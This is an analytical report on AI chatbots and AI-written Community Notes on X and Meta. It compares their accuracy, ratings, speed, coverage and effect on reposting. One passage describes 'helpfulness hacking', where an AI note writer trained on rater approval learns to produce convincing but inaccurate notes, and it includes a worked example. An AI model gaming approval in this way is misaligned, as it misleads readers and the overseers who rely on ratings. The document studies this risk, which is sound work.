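
The best chatbots now make few mistakes on straightforward questions about recent news. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) put 150 questions a day to six models for 14 days and found an average accuracy of 88.1%. Gemini 3 Flash made about one error in 22 questions, and GPT-5 about one in seven. Checking a new rumour is harder than answering a question about reported news, so chatbots probably make more errors when fact-checking.

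A chatbot that is right 95% of the time, slightly below Gemini 3 Flash's score, would give 50,000 wrong answers in a million. At GPT-5's rate, it would give about 143,000. How often a "false" verdict is correct also depends on what share of the posts are false. The table assumes that the chatbot is right 95% of the time on both true and false posts.

| One million verdicts | If half of the posts are false | If one post in ten is false |
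|---|---|---|
| False posts rated false | 475,000 | 95,000 |
| False posts rated true | 25,000 | 5,000 |
| True posts rated false | 25,000 | 45,000 |
| True posts rated true | 475,000 | 855,000 |
| Share of "false" verdicts that are wrong | 5% | 32% |

The middle column resembles chatbot checks on X, where Grok rated about half of the questioned posts true. The right-hand column is closer to a platform where the same chatbot labels every post, including the many that nobody doubts. Almost a third of its warnings would then be on accurate posts, even though the chatbot would be no worse at judging them. An AI note writer that works through large feeds has the same problem, which is a good reason for it to discard most of its drafts.

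At the 2025 rate of about 6,400 requests a day, a 5% error rate would mean about 320 wrong replies daily. These errors would cluster because many users ask about the same viral post. A single difficult fake can produce dozens of wrong answers in an afternoon, as the airport video did. Indicator's *who gets grokked the most* therefore advises against trusting Grok on any one fast-moving story or war picture, even though its verdicts may be right more often than not.

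*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) found that AI fact-checkers significantly changed people's trust in news even when their answers were wrong or inconclusive. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that a chatbot usually gives a better answer when the user asks it to look at the evidence and sources again.

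## Do raters find AI notes more helpful and neutral than human ones?

The same volunteers rate AI and human notes on X, so researchers can compare them. Miller and colleagues explain that raters see purple text identifying a note as AI-generated, so the comparison isn't blind, and a rating may reflect the rater's opinion of AI as well as of the note.

### A field test on the same posts

The most careful comparison is *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker's test of the MIT writer. From 1 November 2025 to 31 January 2026, the writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 English-language posts. Human volunteers wrote 1,332 notes on 814 of those posts. Altogether, 42,521 people gave the notes 108,169 ratings. Li and Bakker left out notes by other AI writers, whose methods they couldn't document.

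| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Became Helpful | 13.07% | 18.02% |
| Became Not Helpful | 1.12% | 4.13% |
| Average helpfulness score | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |

X displayed more of the human writers' notes, but the AI notes had fewer than half as many ratings, largely because they arrived later. X offered a post to AI writers only after enough users had flagged it, whereas people could write a note as soon as they saw the post. On posts with both kinds, 66% of the human notes appeared before the AI note. Early notes get more ratings because they are visible for longer and in a more prominent position. A late note may never get the ratings it needs to be displayed, and having few ratings also lowers its score.

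### Two corrections for late submission

Li and Bakker's first correction was to study individual ratings instead of each note's final status. They counted a helpful rating as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0. A statistical model then estimated how much higher people rated AI notes, allowing for differences between raters and between notes. The answer depends on the rater factor *f*, which is negative for raters on the left and positive for those on the right:

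AI advantage = 0.104 − 0.087*f* − 0.190*f*²

The advantage is about ten percentage points at the centre, where *f* is zero. According to the formula, it shrinks quickly as *f* moves away from zero.

| Rater factor | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advantage, in points | 0 | 10 | 10 | 1 | −17 |

On the right, the AI advantage disappears at a factor of about 0.55, and beyond that the formula gives human notes the advantage. De and colleagues classify raters beyond 0.5 in either direction as ideologically extreme. A single curve fitted to all raters can be misleading at its ends, but the pattern was similar when Li and Bakker sorted the raters into three groups. AI notes had an advantage of about ten points in the centre and on the left, and only one point on the right. A simpler average, which doesn't adjust for who rated which note, shows a larger AI advantage among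 right-leaning raters, who found the average AI note helpful 73.1% of the time and the average human note 67.5% of the time.

Li and Bakker conclude that AI notes get better ratings across the political spectrum. This is true of all three groups, but only narrowly on the right. That matters because a note needs approval from both sides, so ten extra points on the left help less if ratings on the right barely rise. X's volunteers may also differ from those on Meta's apps or TikTok, where nobody has published a comparable test.

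The second correction kept only the ratings of people who had rated every note on a post and recalculated the scores from those. In the remaining 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes, AI notes scored 0.21 on average and human notes 0.18. After adjusting for differences between posts, the gap was 0.019, small but unlikely to be due to chance. On these ratings, 2.40% of AI notes and 1.89% of human notes would have become Helpful, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both rates are low because the notes had only about eight ratings each. Some timing effects could still remain, because a person who read the human note first might have judged the AI note by what they had just learned.

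Other checks mostly suggest that AI and human notes are about equally likely to be displayed. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, 27.9% of AI notes and 27.0% of human ones reached Helpful status. For notes written within an hour of each other on the same post, the rates were 21.6% for AI and 22.8% for human notes, though this comparison covers only 190 AI notes.

Perhaps the most telling figures come from 21,978 cases in which one person rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post. The person gave both notes the same rating in 71.0% of cases. When the ratings differed, they favored the AI note slightly more often (15.8% of all cases) than the human note (13.2%).

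Li and Bakker are academics at MIT, but they have ties to the programme they tested. They and three of the X employees who run Community Notes wrote the 2025 paper that proposed AI note writers (Li and colleagues), and Li and Bakker thank those three employees for discussions about the field test. But they have released the writer's code and instructions, and X's ratings are public, so a sceptic can rerun the analysis with different corrections. They also published the raw result that went against their own writer.

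### Why the Helpful rates differ so much

R Street compared far more notes and found a much bigger difference. It included 31,464 notes by 24 AI accounts and 392,451 by humans, all written between September 2025 and March 2026. The table shows its results alongside the others.

| Count | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker: Helpful, on the MIT writer's posts | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| R Street: Helpful, all notes | 18.0% | 8.9% |
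| R Street: Helpful, only notes rated Helpful or Not Helpful | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| De and colleagues: Helpful, February to May 2026 | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| DiResta: Helpful, X's own AI accounts, deleted notes included | about 9% | – |

The choice of posts probably explains much of the disagreement. R Street compared AI notes on posts that AI writers had picked with human notes on all posts. Li and Bakker's human notes were all on posts that several users had flagged and an AI writer had then judged worth correcting. On those posts, human notes succeeded twice as often as they do in general, and as often as the AI notes in R Street's data. The match could be a coincidence, since the two studies cover different posts, but it suggests that AI writers could owe most of their two-to-one lead in R Street's data to picking promising posts, a useful skill, rather than to writing better notes.

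R Street's human notes are also a mixed group. Only 82.4% of them called a post misleading. Excluding the rest, which X never displays, would raise the human Helpful rate from 8.9% to about 10.9%. Many other human notes warn of cryptocurrency scams, a subject AI writers rarely cover. R Street identified AI writers by their enrolment through X's official interface, so some of the notes it counted as human were not written by humans. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes an account outside that interface that had posted more than 50,000 warnings about deceptive websites in a year.

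R Street's second measure, the Verdict Success Rate, leaves out every undecided note. It is meant to measure quality separately from the shortage of ratings, but it covers only 20% of the AI notes and 13% of the human ones. The same calculation on Li and Bakker's figures, which compare AI and human notes on the same posts, gives 92% for AI notes and 81% for human notes. That is a gap of 11 points instead of 20. AI notes do better mainly because raters seldom reject them outright.

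Deleting notes can raise both the Helpful rate and the Verdict Success Rate. Suppose an AI writer submits 200 notes, 18 become Helpful, and it deletes 100 of the others. Its Helpful rate is 9% if deleted notes are counted and 18% if they aren't. *X handed fact-checking to the crowd. Then it became the crowd* (DiResta, 2026) included deleted notes and found a rate of about 9% for the accounts that run X's Community Writer. If R Street's data left out deleted notes, the writers behind its 18% may have been no more successful than those accounts. Deleting notes before raters reject them also raises the Verdict Success Rate, because those notes never count as rejections.

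DiResta describes 9% as similar to other leading AI writers and worse than some of the most prolific people. Miller and colleagues, who run the Community Writer, report that it has a higher Helpful rate than the other groups of writers they compared. They counted only notes that had a verdict, had been deleted by their author, or had enough ratings. Both statements can be true, since a group's average can be low even if some of its members are excellent. *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes on X* (Mantzarlis, 2025) gives an example from the programme's first months. The leading AI writer, which X had given the alias Zesty Walnut Grackle, had the most Helpful notes, 174, but needed 1,143 attempts. The runner-up, a person, had 105 out of 443, and another person had 53 out of 69.

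AI notes no longer always have a timing disadvantage. By June 2026 the Community Writer had access to larger lists of posts, and it published first on 60% of the posts where it and another writer both had a note that stayed up. Publishing first now gives its notes the extra exposure that human notes had in Li and Bakker's test. A raw comparison from 2026 may therefore overstate how well AI notes do by as much as the 2025 comparison understated it.

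R Street, which favours light regulation, uses its results to argue against European-style rules on content moderation and for keeping American platforms' legal protections. It announced the study as *AI Note Writers Outperform Humans on X's Community Notes Platform*, a stronger claim than a comparison across different posts can support. X also has reasons to like the results. Keith Coleman, the X vice-president behind the programme, told Indicator that "people clearly value notes from AI writers", citing the growing number on display. But that number would also grow if AI writers submitted more notes of the same quality.

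### More neutral, but more often unnecessary

Raters can attach tags to explain a rating, and R Street reports how often each tag appeared among the unhelpful ratings. Those percentages can mislead because a smaller share of ratings were unhelpful for AI notes (31.8%) than for human notes (35.3%). The last two columns of the table therefore show each tag as a share of all ratings, calculated by multiplying its percentage by the unhelpful share.

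| Complaint | Unhelpful ratings: AI | Unhelpful ratings: human | All ratings: AI | All ratings: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note not needed | 50.6% | 42.4% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Incorrect | 31.9% | 31.6% | 10.1% | 11.2% |
| Opinion or speculation | 28.4% | 39.2% | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Argumentative or biased | 21.2% | 33.3% | 6.7% | 11.8% |

Raters complained of bias little more than half as often with AI notes as with human ones. The eight-point gap in "not needed" complaints, which R Street treats as the AI writers' main weakness, shrinks to about one point when we count all ratings. Unnecessary notes are common in both groups. They stand out among complaints about AI notes partly because those notes draw fewer complaints of other kinds.

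Li and Bakker's tags show the same pattern on posts that had both kinds of note. Among ratings that were less than fully helpful, raters marked AI notes as biased 15.4% of the time and human notes 22.3%. For speculation, the figures were 22.4% and 26.7%. But raters marked AI notes as "not needed" more often, at 36.6% against 25.7% for human notes. Li and Bakker attribute this to the AI writer taking jokes, satire and personal opinions too literally. The AI notes' late arrival may also have contributed, since a second note can seem unnecessary when a good one is already there.

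R Street gives examples of AI notes that were correct but irrelevant. One identified where a meme character came from, under a joke about pop culture. Another said that a public figure was at a security conference in Germany, although the post was about what people had discussed there. A search engine is little help in such cases, because the facts are correct and the difficulty is understanding what the post means.

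The sources in AI notes probably help them seem neutral. Li and Bakker's AI writer cited Reuters in 7.7% of its notes, compared with 1.6% for human writers. Human writers linked to other posts on X far more often (18.7% against 4.2%), and 2.6% of their notes linked to Grok. Raters were more likely to praise the AI notes for good sources (58.2% against 51.2%). The AI notes were also harder to read and a third longer. These differences don't explain the ratings very well, though. After Li and Bakker adjusted for length, number of links, reading level and tone, the AI notes' advantage at the centre fell only from 10.4 points to 8.8.

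A tag about biased language also covers only one kind of neutrality. A writer could use even-handed wording in every note and still correct one party's politicians more often than the other's. Indicator makes a related complaint, that AI writers concentrate on subjects and languages that reflect how their developers set them up. Raters judge one note at a time, so they would have trouble noticing even a blatant skew in what gets corrected.

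### Where the advantage shrinks

Li and Bakker repeated their rating-level analysis for each subject and type of post. The figures below are for raters at the political centre.

| Subject of the post | AI advantage, in points | Margin of error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Health and medicine | 17.0 | ±10 |
| Conspiracy theories and pseudoscience | 14.5 | ±8 |
| Politics and elections | 11.3 | ±4 |
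| Wars and international affairs | 7.4 | ±4 |
| Celebrities and viral stories | 7.0 | ±4 |
| AI-generated content | 3.1 | ±7 |

The AI writer did best on subjects with plenty of authoritative sources. Its advantage was larger on posts with only text (12.7 points) than on posts with video (8.6). For AI-generated content, we can't tell whether it had an advantage, because the margin of error includes both a small disadvantage and the ten-point advantage it had overall. The MIT writer had no tools for checking pictures, though, so a real weakness is plausible.

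AI writers nevertheless target fakes more often than people do. R Street found that they ticked "manipulated media" on 39.4% of their notes, compared with 13.3% for human writers, and suggests that AI has a natural advantage at detecting altered pictures. But the tick only records what the writer believed about the post. Li and Bakker's ratings don't support the idea that AI writers are better at this than people, at least when the AI uses ordinary search tools. A volunteer who has seen the original photograph, or who knows what the school hall in Eastmere looks like, has evidence that an AI writer with those tools can't easily get.

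### Approval is not accuracy

None of these comparisons checked whether the notes were true. Raters may approve of a note for its tone, its links or its conclusion. The "incorrect" tag comes closest to measuring accuracy, and raters applied it about equally often to AI and human notes in both studies. But raters can only tag the errors they notice, and some may tag a note as incorrect because they dislike what it says.

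Raters do catch some mistakes. CJR found one AI note which said that Donald Trump's presidency had ended in January 2021, with no mention that he was president again, and another that called him a private citizen. Volunteers voted against both. But even a rejected note can do harm, particularly when it comes from one of the programme's most successful writers. In October 2025, one of these, Zesty Walnut Grackle, proposed a note wrongly saying that a new MSNBC video of a large "No Kings" protest in Boston was from 2017. The note never passed the vote, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz used the claim in a post that he later deleted.

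Some evidence suggests that raters also approve notes they shouldn't. In *Beyond the Crowd*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) used AI judges to check 634 health notes that X's raters had found Helpful. The judges assessed in three stages whether the evidence was relevant, whether the note represented it correctly, and whether the note would help a reader. Only 73% passed all three stages, and the researchers conclude that raters often mistake fluent writing for accuracy.

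Some of the 27% of notes that failed may have been irrelevant or unhelpful rather than false. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged relevance and correctness, and it was also one of the 15 models whose notes the study compared with human ones. AI judges may favour AI's writing style. The human experts who reviewed vaccine notes for *JAMA* were far more favourable, finding 97% entirely accurate. Wu and colleagues have shown that a note's approval doesn't always match its quality, but their estimate of how often the two differ is weakly supported.

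The gap matters more once developers train an AI writer on ratings. Li and colleagues describe a possible method in which one model learns to predict how people with different viewpoints would rate a draft, software calculates a likely helpfulness score from those predictions, and training rewards the writer for high scores. They warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which the writer learns to produce notes that sound balanced and well researched but aren't accurate. A stronger model could also assemble respectable-looking evidence for a false claim, which would make the error harder for a volunteer to spot.

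An invented example shows why the usual statistics might not reveal this. Suppose a writer submits 1,000 notes, 900 accurate and 100 with an error. Raters approve 15% of the accurate notes and 5% of the faulty ones, so X displays 135 accurate notes and five faulty ones. The writer then learns to make its faulty notes as convincing as its accurate ones, and raters approve 15% of those too. X still displays 135 accurate notes, but now 15 faulty ones. The Helpful rate rises from 14% to 15%, which looks like progress, but the share of displayed notes with an error rises from 3.6% to 10%.

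X already does a version of this training. According to Miller and colleagues, CN Grok, one of the Community Writer's two drafting models, learned from information about what people had found helpful. Nobody has shown that it hacks the ratings. Its drafts must also pass filters, one of which compares a note's sources with the pictures in the post. But the other filters mostly predict approval, so they would tend to let through notes that are good at winning it.

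*Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026) asked 29 professional fact-checkers about community notes and AI note writers. They thought both could support their work but not replace it, which is unsurprising because their jobs are at stake. Someone who isn't trying to win raters' votes would still have to check a sample of the approved notes to find out how many are accurate.

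## Do corrections reach enough posts, soon enough?

A note system helps only if accurate notes appear in time and on enough misleading posts.

### The wait for a typical note

Suppose an AI writer finds a misleading post in X's XXL feed when the post is 185 minutes old, the median there according to Miller and colleagues, and takes ten minutes to research and draft a note. Raters must then assess the note, and R Street found that the median wait for a verdict was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human ones. X would therefore display the note a little more than nine hours after the post went up. If the AI writer were restricted to the Small feed, where the median age was 604 minutes, the delay would be about 16 hours. In Eastmere, where the false post appeared at 9 a.m. and the polls close at 8 p.m., X would display the note from the XXL feed at about 6.15 p.m. and the one from the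 Small feed after 1 a.m.

The median total wait can differ from the sum of the medians, though. If three notes took 1, 3 and 20 hours to write and then 20, 6 and 1 hours to get a verdict, the medians would be 3 and 6 hours, which sum to 9. But the total waits would be 21, 9 and 21 hours, with a median of 21. The figures for X also come from different periods and posts. Most posts in the XXL feed never get a note, and R Street's waiting times, from September 2025 to March 2026, include notes that raters found Not Helpful.

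Researchers who measured the whole wait directly found longer delays, mostly in data from before X allowed AI writers. Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025), in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, found that the median post got its first Helpful note after 15.3 hours, based on notes written between January 2023 and May 2025. ISD, a non-profit that studies online extremism and disinformation, gives a median of more than 15 hours in its *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025). IDZ (2025), a research institute in Germany, found a median of 19 hours for notes in German.

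| Median wait, in hours | Post to first note written | Note written to verdict | Post to visible note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Razuvayevskaya and colleagues: all notes, 2023 to May 2025 | – | 6.2 (Helpful only) | 15.3 |
| *Asking Grok*: posts on which users called Grok, March to May 2025 | 10.0 | – | 21.0 |
| Wu and colleagues: health notes | 10.4 | 7.2 | – |
| IDZ: notes in German | – | – | 19 |
| R Street: AI notes, September 2025 to March 2026 | – | 6.0 | – |
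| R Street: human notes, same months | – | 6.3 | – |

The wait for raters is six or seven hours everywhere. The time before anyone writes a note is longer and probably easier to reduce.

### Why faster drafting saves so little

Drafting is a small part of the delay. An AI that wrote its note in one minute instead of twenty would save 19 minutes out of more than nine hours, or about 3%. *Better with Experience* (2026), a study of AI-written health notes, acknowledges that faster writing alone does not shorten the delay in crowd rating. AI notes don't get through rating any faster than human notes. In R Street's data, 12.7% of AI notes had a verdict within two hours, compared with 16.3% of human notes, and in both groups about one in ten took 45 hours or longer.

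R Street reports that the monthly median fell from about 7.5 hours to nearly five by early 2026, and expects it to keep falling. Part of that fall may only reflect when R Street downloaded the data. It did so on 23 March 2026, so a note written in mid-March could count only if it got its verdict within days.

An AI writer can save much more time by finding the post sooner. The newest tenth of posts in the XXL feed are at most nine minutes old, compared with 125 minutes in the Small feed. People and AI together may also have become quicker to start. *Asking Grok* found that in spring 2025, the first note typically came about four hours after users asked Grok to verify a post, and the first Helpful note came about 15 hours after the request. Wack and Warren found that in January and February 2026, the median was half an hour for the first note and 7.3 hours for the first displayed one. The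 two studies sampled posts differently, so the improvement could be smaller than it looks. AI writers can't account for most of it, because they wrote only about a tenth of the notes in those two months. Almost all of the 7.3 hours was spent waiting for ratings.

Starting early may shorten that wait as well. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues sorted notes by how long after the post they were written. Later notes took longer to become Helpful (a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match) and became Helpful less often (−0.51). An early note appears while people are still there to rate it. But an obscure post tends to get both a late note and few raters, so some of the correlation would exist even if timing made no difference.

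### Six hours or 14 days?

In July 2025, the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (DDIA) reported a much longer average delay of 14 days between a note's submission and its publication, down from more than 100 days in 2022. Chopra (2025), in *More than 90% of X's Community Notes are never published*, repeated the figure for a wider audience.

A few very slow notes can pull an average far above the median, but they can't fully explain an average of 14 days here. X fixes a note's status two weeks after someone writes it, so the average could reach 14 days only if practically every note took the full two weeks. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found an average of 21.7 hours from writing to Helpful status, which does reflect a slow minority but is far below 14 days.

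DDIA probably timed a different event. Its report describes notes as published "in a definite way", which may refer to when their status became permanent. X announced the two-week lock in January 2023 and applied it to older notes at the same time, so notes from 2022 would have become permanent only after months. That fits DDIA's figure of more than 100 days. DDIA doesn't give this explanation, but if it is right, the 14 days measure how long X took to stop reconsidering a note, and readers could have seen the note from the first afternoon.

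Readers could also have stopped seeing a note after it first appeared. R Street timed 7,423 AI notes up to their first verdict, but only 6,391 still had a verdict when it downloaded the data. Presumably the other 14% had returned to Needs More Ratings as more votes came in. Among human notes, 21% had lost their verdict. The median of six hours is therefore the time to a first verdict, which may not last.

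### How many views are left?

Whether nine or 15 hours is too slow depends on how quickly people see a post. *The Half-Life of a Tweet* (Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan, 2023) estimated that the median tweet gets half of its views within about 80 minutes. After 24 hours, about 95% of tweets were getting practically no new views.

To get a note, a post has to stay popular long enough to attract raters, and most tweets don't. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of four years of research, puts the average delay for notes at 15 hours, by which time a post has typically reached 80% of its audience. *Needs More Ratings* (2026), which proposes changing the rule for selecting notes instead of writing more of them, cites the same 80% figure for likes, reposts and other engagement.

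We can use that figure for a rough estimate of what a faster note would gain. If views fade at a steady rate, the share still to come after *t* hours is

share left = 2^(−*t*/*H*),

where *H* is the half-life, the time in which a post gets half of its views. If 20% are left after 15 hours, *H* is about 6.5 hours, or nearly five times the half-life of the median tweet.

| Note appears after | Views still to come, half-life 6.5 hours | Views still to come, half-life 80 minutes |
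|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 72% | 21% |
| 6 hours | 53% | 4% |
| 9 hours | 38% | 1% |
| 15 hours | 20% | under 0.1% |
| 24 hours | 8% | practically none |

For a long-lived post, cutting the wait from 15 hours to nine nearly doubles the number of views with a note. But even an AI writer that found the post and wrote its note instantly would miss almost half of the audience, because rating takes six hours. For an ordinary post, a note after six hours comes too late to reach much of the audience. Views of real posts don't decline this smoothly, since a large account can revive an old falsehood with one repost, and a note already on the post then reaches all the new viewers.

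The review also cites a finding that only 13.5% of Helpful notes appear by the time a post reaches its half-life, so about six in seven arrive after most of the audience has seen the post.

Coverage and speed are both worse in emergencies. ISD sampled high-engagement false claims on X about Hurricanes Helene and Milton, which hit the United States in autumn 2024. Only 10% received a visible note, after 46 hours on average. A few very slow notes may have raised that average, but people decide whether to evacuate or where to look for help in much less than two days. X had no AI note writers then, and nobody has published a similar count for a disaster since.

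### What AI writers add

Daily Helpful notes have risen 86% since X admitted AI writers, but that figure includes notes written by people, so it doesn't show how much AI contributed. By R Street's count, AI writers' output grew from 93 notes in September 2025 to 8,109 in February 2026. In June, the Community Writer alone proposed 41% of all notes on X.

A better measure of AI writers' contribution is how many posts would lack a Helpful note without them. Among posts that had a Helpful note in June, 42% had no note proposed by a person, 30% had none proposed by an AI, and 28% had both. If people would have written nothing on that 42%, AI writers raised the number of posts with a Helpful note by 72%, from 58 to 100.

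That is an upper limit for this group of posts. Miller and colleagues take the absence of human notes as a sign that contributors saw the AI note, thought it was good and didn't bother to write another. If they are right, some of those contributors would have written a note if the AI hadn't already written one. R Street found that AI notes displaced few human ones early on. People wrote between about 60,000 and 70,000 notes in every full month from September 2025 to February 2026, while AI output was growing fast. It is less clear whether volunteers kept writing at that rate once one AI writer produced two in five notes.

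The 30% shows that AI hasn't made the volunteers redundant. Miller and colleagues say that human notes often do well on fast-changing or nuanced subjects, which would include many election-day rumours.

AI writers also get some notes out sooner. The Community Writer is first on 60% of the posts that both it and other writers write notes for. It wrote 52% of all Helpful notes, and these received 55% of the views, so on average each was seen about 13% more often than a Helpful note by anyone else, which is a modest gain. Miller and colleagues credit its speed, but its preference for posts that are likely to get many ratings could have the same effect.

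AI writers can examine only a limited set of posts. Those in the XXL feed account for 8.1% of all views on X, and the Community Writer's selection model cuts this to 5.8%. Many of the other views are of posts that need no correction, such as holiday pictures and football results. If any of the other posts contain falsehoods, X has not yet been able to detect doubts about them.

### Chatbot checks are early for the person who asks

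In Wack and Warren's sample from early 2026, Grok's median reply time was 59 seconds, and three-quarters of its replies came within 75 seconds. On posts that eventually displayed a note, the note appeared a median of 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. Only about one in nine of these notes was up within an hour of that question, including those displayed before anyone asked, and 83% were up within a day.

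However, the 59 seconds start only when a user asks. *Asking Grok* examined 169,137 exchanges with Grok and found that requests to verify something came a median of six hours after the post. By the estimate above, a post of the kind that gets notes would have had nearly half its views by then. So the person who asks gets a check almost immediately, but for the post's audience as a whole, the check comes only a few hours before a note would.

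Most people who see a post never see Grok's reply to it. The median reply from Grok got 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. About 80% of requests were replies within an existing conversation, so Grok's answer appeared one level further down. To find it, a reader has to open the post and scroll through what may be hundreds of comments. A crowd note appears directly under the post, where people can see it as they scroll past.

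There are about thirty Grok answers for every post with a displayed note. If each answer got 44 views, they would total about 1,320. In Wack and Warren's sample, the middle fifth of posts by popularity had a median of 4,394 likes, and far more people see a post than like it. The average reply must have had more views than the median one, because a few are widely read, but it would take a great many to match one note on a popular post.

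*Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) found that on more than 99% of the misleading posts it studied, a user had posted a correcting comment before anyone wrote the first note. Posts that later displayed a note had gathered a median of 15.5 such comments by the time a first note typically appears. But readers lack a way to tell which comments are right, and Grok's reply appears among them, though under a familiar name.

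Access can also be tightest when people most need an answer. Wack and Warren note that X now limits Grok's replies to paying subscribers when demand is high, which it did not do when they collected their data. Big news events probably raise demand, so a reader in Eastmere without a subscription might get no reply on election morning. Overall demand also seems to be growing. In 2025, researchers counted about 6,400 fact-check requests a day in English to Grok and Perplexity combined. By March 2026, according to Indicator, tens of thousands of users were asking Grok for a fact-check every day, but the counting methods differ, so the increase is uncertain.

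### How many misleading posts get a note?

In Wack and Warren's sample, 3.3% of posts displayed a note, 84.4% had no note of any kind, and the rest had only proposed notes. Among posts that Grok rated false, 7.0% displayed a note. This figure is more useful because the whole sample includes many true posts, though Grok makes mistakes. Weighted by likes, the share rises to 11.1% for posts rated false, compared with 5.3% for the whole sample. These weighted figures may be slightly low because Wack and Warren counted likes in August 2026, after some of the notes could already have reduced them.

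Coverage on X looks better among posts that AFP's American bureau has debunked. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found notes on 20.5% of those posts on X, compared with 3.0% on Instagram.

| Posts counted | Share with a visible note |
|---|---|
| X posts that users asked Grok to verify, spring 2025 (*Asking Grok*) | 2.2% |
| X posts that users asked Grok about, early 2026 (Wack and Warren) | 3.3% |
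| Those that Grok rated false | 7.0% |
| Those that Grok rated false, weighted by likes | 11.1% |
| Hurricane falsehoods with high engagement on X, 2024 (ISD) | 10% |
| X posts that AFP's American bureau debunked (Mantzarlis) | 20.5% |
| Instagram posts that the same bureau debunked (Mantzarlis) | 3.0% |

Coverage on X is higher on lists that focus more on clearly false, widely seen posts. AFP's list gives the most favourable result because journalists tend to pick popular falsehoods and their articles give note writers something to link to. X's coverage of misleading posts with a sizeable audience is probably between 7% and 20%. It may have improved since early 2026, when the Community Writer was still much smaller.

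Writing more notes would close only part of the gap. Among the posts that Grok rated false, those with a proposed note received 49.1% of the likes, yet most of them still ended up without a visible note. The review of four years of research cites a similar result for X as a whole, where 91% of posts with a proposed note never display one. Much of this loss occurs because notes get too few ratings or don't win agreement across political lines.

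How often a proposed note is eventually displayed depends on the post's subject. In Wack and Warren's sample, 20.2% of posts about politics and government had a proposed note, but only 2.7% displayed one. For technology, the figures were 15.2% and 5.1%, so a post with a proposed note was about two and a half times as likely to display one if it was about technology. Popularity mainly affects whether a note gets written. Of the most-liked fifth of posts, 34.4% had a proposed note and 6.2% displayed one, compared with 1.2% and 0.1% of the least-liked fifth. This focus on popular posts makes sense if the aim is to correct what most people see rather than as many posts as possible, but it leaves a falsehood that spreads through many small accounts almost entirely uncorrected.

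Results in English don't always hold for other languages. DDIA found that the share of English notes that X published fell from 9.5% in 2023 to 4.9% in early 2025, while the share of Spanish notes it published rose from 3.6% to 7.1%. IDZ found that X had published 6% of German notes.

### Meta's notes

Meta says its American programme now labels twice as many posts a day as its fact-checkers used to. Mantzarlis accepts that this may be true, but found notes on hardly any of the Instagram posts that AFP had debunked. The posts without notes included false claims about a children's vaccine, the health benefits of nicotine pouches, and voter fraud in New York's mayoral election. Meta replied that its programme is newer than X's and needs time.

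Both sides can be right, because volunteers and professionals choose different posts. Meta told Mantzarlis that it publishes an average of 240 notes a day on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. On X, the Community Writer's roughly 3,600 Helpful notes in four weeks of June were 52% of the total, which implies about 250 a day worldwide. Yet X's notes covered nearly seven times as large a share of the posts that AFP had debunked. Angie Holan, who directs the International Fact-Checking Network, worries that Meta's system appears to correct falsehoods while the most important and divisive claims go without a note. AFP's list supports that worry for Instagram, but one bureau's choices are a narrow test, and Holan's network represents the fact-checkers Meta dropped.

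Around the midterm elections of November 2026, Mantzarlis collected 6,519 notes that Meta displayed between 4 October and 3 November, between 119 and 369 a day. A language model classified 1,669 of them, about a quarter, as about American politics. Some notes were on politicians' posts, which Meta had not allowed fact-checkers to flag under its old programme. But the number of notes per day, the figure Meta advertises, includes the many that only added unnecessary context or an opinion.

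Timing on Meta's apps is harder to assess. According to the Oversight Board, Meta promised to publish data comparable to X's, which would include every note's ratings and status history. In early November the company was publishing only a page linking to about 40 notes from the previous 24 hours, and Mantzarlis had to gather the rest from a data feed behind that page. Without the status histories, outsiders can't tell how long Meta's notes wait for approval, or how many of the election notes appeared before people voted.

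## Do corrections change what people believe and share?

Someone who reads a note may stop believing the post, or may still believe it but decide not to repost it. The evidence on sharing comes from real posts on X, where researchers can count reposts. Researchers have to ask people what they believe, so most of the evidence on belief comes from paid online experiments.

### Sharing after a note appears

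Posts get fewer reposts as they age, so a simple before-and-after comparison would credit notes with a decline that would have happened anyway. To avoid this, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, followed 40,078 posts on which someone had proposed a note between March and June 2023. X displayed a note on 6,757 of them. For each of those, the researchers built a *synthetic control*, a weighted average of posts whose notes X never displayed. They chose the weights so that the control matched the noted post's views, replies, likes and reposts as closely as possible until the note appeared. They then estimated the note's effect as the gap between the two over the next 48 hours.

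| | Reduction after the note appeared | Reduction over the post's whole life | Share still to come when the note appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 46.1% | 11.6% | 25% |
| Likes | 44.1% | 13.3% | 30% |
| Replies | 21.9% | 6.9% | 32% |
| Views | 13.5% | 5.5% | 41% |

The last column follows from the other two, because

whole-life reduction = reduction after the note × share still to come without it.

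Once notes appeared, they nearly halved reposting, but about three-quarters of the reposts had already happened. In Eastmere, a quarter of the views came after the note. If reposts followed the same pattern and the note halved the later ones, it prevented one repost in eight. Views fell much less than reposts, presumably because many people see a post without anyone reposting it to them. Those people at least see the note too.

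Notes reduced reposts far more when they appeared early. Those that X displayed within 12 hours cut a post's total reposts by 24.9%, those displayed between 12 and 23 hours cut them by 12.3%, and those displayed after 47 hours barely changed them. The most delayed notes may even have revived interest in old posts, which gained 13.6% more new views and 27% more new replies than their twins, though fewer likes and reposts.

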